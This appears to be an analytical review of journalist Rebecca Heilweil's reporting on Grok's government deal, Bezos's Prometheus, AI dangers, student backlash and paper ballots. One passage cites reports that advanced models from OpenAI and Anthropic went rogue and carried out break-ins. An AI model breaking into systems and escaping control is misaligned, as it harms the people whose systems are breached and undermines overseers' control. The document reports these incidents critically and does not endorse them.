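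FedScoop reported this in *Grok for gov?*, a story supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. A GSA spokesperson said only that the agency was evaluating several AI products. The story showed staff interest in Grok but no decision to buy it. That interest was newsworthy because Grok had produced antisemitic posts on Musk's social network X that week. The GitHub page was no longer public after the article came out.

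Days later, xAI announced a Defense Department contract and Grok for Government, a set of products for federal customers, FedScoop's *Elon Musk's Grok is now working with the US government* reported. But in August, GSA left Grok out of USAi, its new government-wide AI platform. Wired reported that a planned deal had collapsed because of the antisemitic posts. GSA told FedScoop that it had not made a final decision and that its safety team was still evaluating the models, *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reported.

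GSA (2025) announced a deal on 25 September, offering Grok to agencies for $0.42 per agency until March 2027. Miranda Nazzaro, not Heilweil, wrote FedScoop's article about it, *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. A GSA official told Nazzaro that the safety team had tried to reproduce the reported problems and found that Grok 4 met its guidelines. Several Democratic lawmakers had complained to GSA after FedScoop's July report, but going by Wired's account, the posts themselves explain the delay better than the complaints do.

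The low price did not make Grok popular. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) found more than 400 uses of AI in the 2025 inventories that named a vendor. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 based on OpenAI's models. The spreadsheet that FedScoop's experts criticized in 2023 did not name vendors, so it could not have supported this comparison. But many agencies still leave the vendor's name blank, and the inventories exclude the Pentagon, which has a $200 million deal with xAI.

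## Fast Company: investigations and opinion on AI

### Prometheus and Starlink

Private companies, unlike federal agencies, do not have to publish inventories of their AI projects, so Heilweil needed other kinds of evidence at Fast Company. On 18 November 2026 she published an investigation of Prometheus, an AI company run by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the physicist Vik Bajaj, which the headline described as "shrouded in secrecy". According to the article's summary on Authory, a website that collects journalists' work, she looked into the backgrounds of 130 employees and found that Prometheus was recruiting from aerospace, biotechnology, defence and other fields. Fast Company also assembled a database of the workforce.

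Bezos had already explained the company's purpose in general terms. In Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), he said that adding 10 percent more thrust to an existing jet engine could take its manufacturer ten years. Prometheus was building tools to help engineers turn an idea into a manufactured product at least ten times faster. Stanciuc's *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation* (2026) described the goal as an "artificial general engineer" and named JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock among the investors.

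The day before Heilweil's article came out, Bezos and Bajaj discussed the company on stage in California. 宇航猿 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, reported their claim that the system could design an analogue chip, a radio device or a valve in 12 hours. Such work had taken teams of 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, was privately testing the tools on two projects. Outsiders had almost no way to check what Bezos said, because the tools were not open to the public and the company's website showed little more than a logo.

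A company is unlikely to hire many specialists it has no use for, so the backgrounds of Prometheus's staff suggest which industries it is interested in, but not which products it is making. An aerospace engineer there might be designing parts, checking the software's designs or selling the software to former colleagues.

Heilweil's findings fit what Bezos had said. Aerospace matches jet engines, and biotechnology matches medical devices, which Axios had also mentioned as a possible use. Defence is a less obvious match. It could mean that Prometheus wants military customers, or only that many aerospace engineers have worked for military suppliers. Many people had guessed from the size of the company's funding that Bezos would build humanoid robots, which he denied on stage. The article's summary does not list robotics among the main fields, which weakly supports his denial.

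Heilweil's 130 employees were roughly half of the about 250 at Prometheus. If, hypothetically, 39 of the 130 (30 percent) had come from aerospace, the share in the whole company could be anywhere from 16 to 64 percent, depending on the other employees. The extremes are unlikely, but the missing employees may differ from the others, since people on the most secret projects probably have the least public information about them.

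Her April 2026 article on complaints about SpaceX's Starlink relied on government records, as much of her work at FedScoop had. She found that the service had become a lifeline and, for some customers, a headache. Like the examples Recode's readers sent in, the complaints show what goes wrong better than how often it happens, because the rate also depends on how many customers Starlink has.

Heilweil has also written shorter reports on practical uses of AI. In July 2026 she covered a wheeled robot dog that monitors air quality at New York's LaGuardia Airport. In October she covered an AI tool that helped the company Colossal narrow down the genetic changes needed to recreate the dodo.

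### Interviews

In June 2026 Heilweil interviewed Elizabeth Minor, head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for new international law on autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without human intervention. Minor wants people to stay in control of AI weapons and is pushing for international rules to limit autonomous ones before they become normal in war. Governments were still negotiating five months later. Foulkes (2026), in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting legally binding controls at talks in Geneva, and that campaigners feared time was running out.

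The next month she returned to hiring, one of her first subjects at Recode, in an interview with David Paffenholz, chief executive of the AI recruitment platform Juicebox. The headline called the cover letter "officially dead" and said AI had created a paradox for job seekers. Paffenholz discussed the advantages and drawbacks of the new way of job hunting. Like LinkedIn in her 2019 article, he has a commercial interest in how people see AI recruiting.

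### Danger without superintelligence

Heilweil published *AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous* on 5 October 2026, after a month of public argument about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) traced the argument to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

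Heilweil's argument is close to Franzen's. She wrote that today's models are already lowering the barriers to fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons development. These barriers are the skill, time or money that a crime requires. A model can lower them without surpassing human experts, as long as it helps non-experts do more of what experts can do. Her claim is easier to test than a forecast about superintelligence because researchers can compare people who have a model's help with people who don't.

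The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which Tech Policy Press described as reportedly better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human hackers. Anthropic gave access to only roughly fifty organizations because a public release could cause damage. This restriction keeps most criminals from using the model's abilities, but only until someone releases a similar one.

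In her May 2026 article *Your AI-dar probably doesn't work*, Heilweil wrote that AI writing has some broad patterns but that people can easily shape it for their own purposes. If so, readers cannot rely on recognizing AI style to protect themselves from fraudulent messages.

Her claim about weapons is harder to support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is direct evidence against her claim for beginners using those models, and a better kind of evidence than a written exam, because making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. But a trial of that size can miss a modest benefit, and this one did not test trained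 biologists.

The models were also more than a year old when Heilweil wrote. In September 2026 Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, its safety report on a newer model. The company treated Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. That supports Heilweil's word "already", but it is a company's judgement about risk, which can include a margin of caution, and not a measurement of what novices achieved. Her claim is plausible for the models of October 2026, but the trial is a good reason not to treat it as proven.

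People who fear more capable AI systems could accept everything on Heilweil's list and still think it leaves out the larger danger. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that a superintelligent system with a wholly different kind of mind might behave in ways people could not predict or understand. Stopping criminals from misusing AI would not prevent harm caused by such a system's own behaviour.

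Some of that problem has arrived without superintelligence. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by advanced models that went rogue. These incidents support Heilweil's headline, but they fit poorly in a list of things that people might do with AI's help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to the other side of the debate. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. Heilweil's argument does not depend on who is right about superintelligence, since present models could be dangerous either way.

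### Students who boo AI

In May 2026 Heilweil wrote two opinion pieces about how people argue over AI. *The Demi Moore-AI debate is missing the point* argued that the backlash to the actress's comments at Cannes showed how conversations about AI keep turning into "shallow pro- and anti-AI tribalism".

*The students booing AI aren't Luddites*, published six days later on 19 May, is about people who don't fit neatly into either camp. Government Technology's *What Graduation Ceremonies Prove About AI Skepticism* is almost certainly a reprint. It has no byline, but it comes from Fast Company, covers the same speeches in the same week and also objects to the label "Luddites".

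The article calls AI "a hobgoblin of bad graduation addresses". Audiences had jeered at least three speakers who mentioned it. Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, called it the next industrial revolution at the University of Central Florida. At the University of Arizona, students jeered Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, even though he acknowledged their fears before urging them to help shape the technology's future. Music executive Scott Borchetta told students at Middle Tennessee State University that they could "hear me now or pay me later".

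Fortune (2026) reported that the Florida crowd cheered when Caulfield said AI had not been a factor in people's lives only a few years ago, and jeered when she said it was now in the palm of their hands.

Some observers found the anger hypocritical, because students are among AI's heaviest users. Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, pointed out that students were still using AI to cheat. The Fast Company article accepts much of this. Professors complained of floods of AI-generated essays, and Princeton was moving to require supervised exams for the first time in a century, largely because of AI. But the article concludes that people can find a technology useful for themselves and still think it is bad for society. Students had reason to worry about AI's effect on society, since entry-level jobs seemed to be disappearing and AI executives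 advertised their products' ability to take over white-collar work.

This is a good answer to the charge of hypocrisy, because a student whose classmates all use AI has a reason to use it too, even if they would all prefer a university without it. The article also suggests, more tentatively, that the more people enjoy AI, the worse they may think it is for society. Its evidence is that young people use AI a lot and are the most likely to think it is bad, and that polls suggest opinion of AI is worsening as use grows.

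Figures for whole groups cannot establish that. Suppose 80 of 100 students use AI and 60 think it is bad. At least 40 of the critics must then use AI, so the article would be right that opposition does not come only from people who avoid it. But if all 20 non-users were critics, only half of the users would be, and using AI would be associated with a better opinion of it.

Heilweil's interview with Tarika Barrett, chief executive of Girls Who Code, came out eight days after the article on graduation speeches. Barrett said scepticism about AI can be a strength. She also discussed students' anxiety about AI and the gap between men's and women's use of it.

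### Paper ballots

On 2 November 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, Heilweil published *In the age of AI, paper ballots are more important than ever*, arguing that paper was a crucial safeguard against digital manipulation. She reasoned that AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks by themselves, had raised new concerns about election interference.

Paper helps because software cannot alter it after the vote. If a hacker changes a machine's count, officials can still compare it with the ballots, and they don't need to check them all. If an attack had changed 2 percent of the machine's records, comparing 200 randomly chosen ballots with their records would have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that was wrong. Without such a check, nobody would learn of the attack from the paper.

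Most of what Heilweil wanted was already in place. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that nearly every US vote now has a paper record that officials can review by hand, while a quarter of votes in 2016 were cast on paperless systems. The center called Anthropic's Mythos model a wake-up call but no reason to panic, and asked for reliable funding for election security. Her article is therefore more useful as an argument for keeping paper records and paying people to check them than as a proposal for change.

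Paper also does not guarantee a secret ballot. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) described a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment that could let someone match voters to their ballots. The flaw does not allow anyone to change a vote, so a recount would not reveal or repair the harm. Experts had known about it for a few years, but were more alarmed now that AI tools were widespread and improving quickly.

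### Guides to using chatbots

Heilweil has also recommended uses for AI despite her warnings about it. Sixteen days after her article on its dangers, she published *6 ways to use AI to actually make you smarter*, about using ChatGPT and Claude to build expertise, learn skills and think more critically. Five days after the article on paper ballots, she offered five tips for getting more out of chatbots, including writing better prompts and making better use of their memory. In September she wrote that chatbots could help people repair products from dishwashers to phones, though manufacturers might not like it.

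In her guide to shopping with AI, published on 23 November, Heilweil suggested using it to find obscure products and hidden discounts and to understand refund policies, but without giving it access to one's money. In *The case for ChatGPT for seniors*, from August, she argued that older people, like teenagers, might benefit from a few extra safeguards as ChatGPT replaces the search bar.
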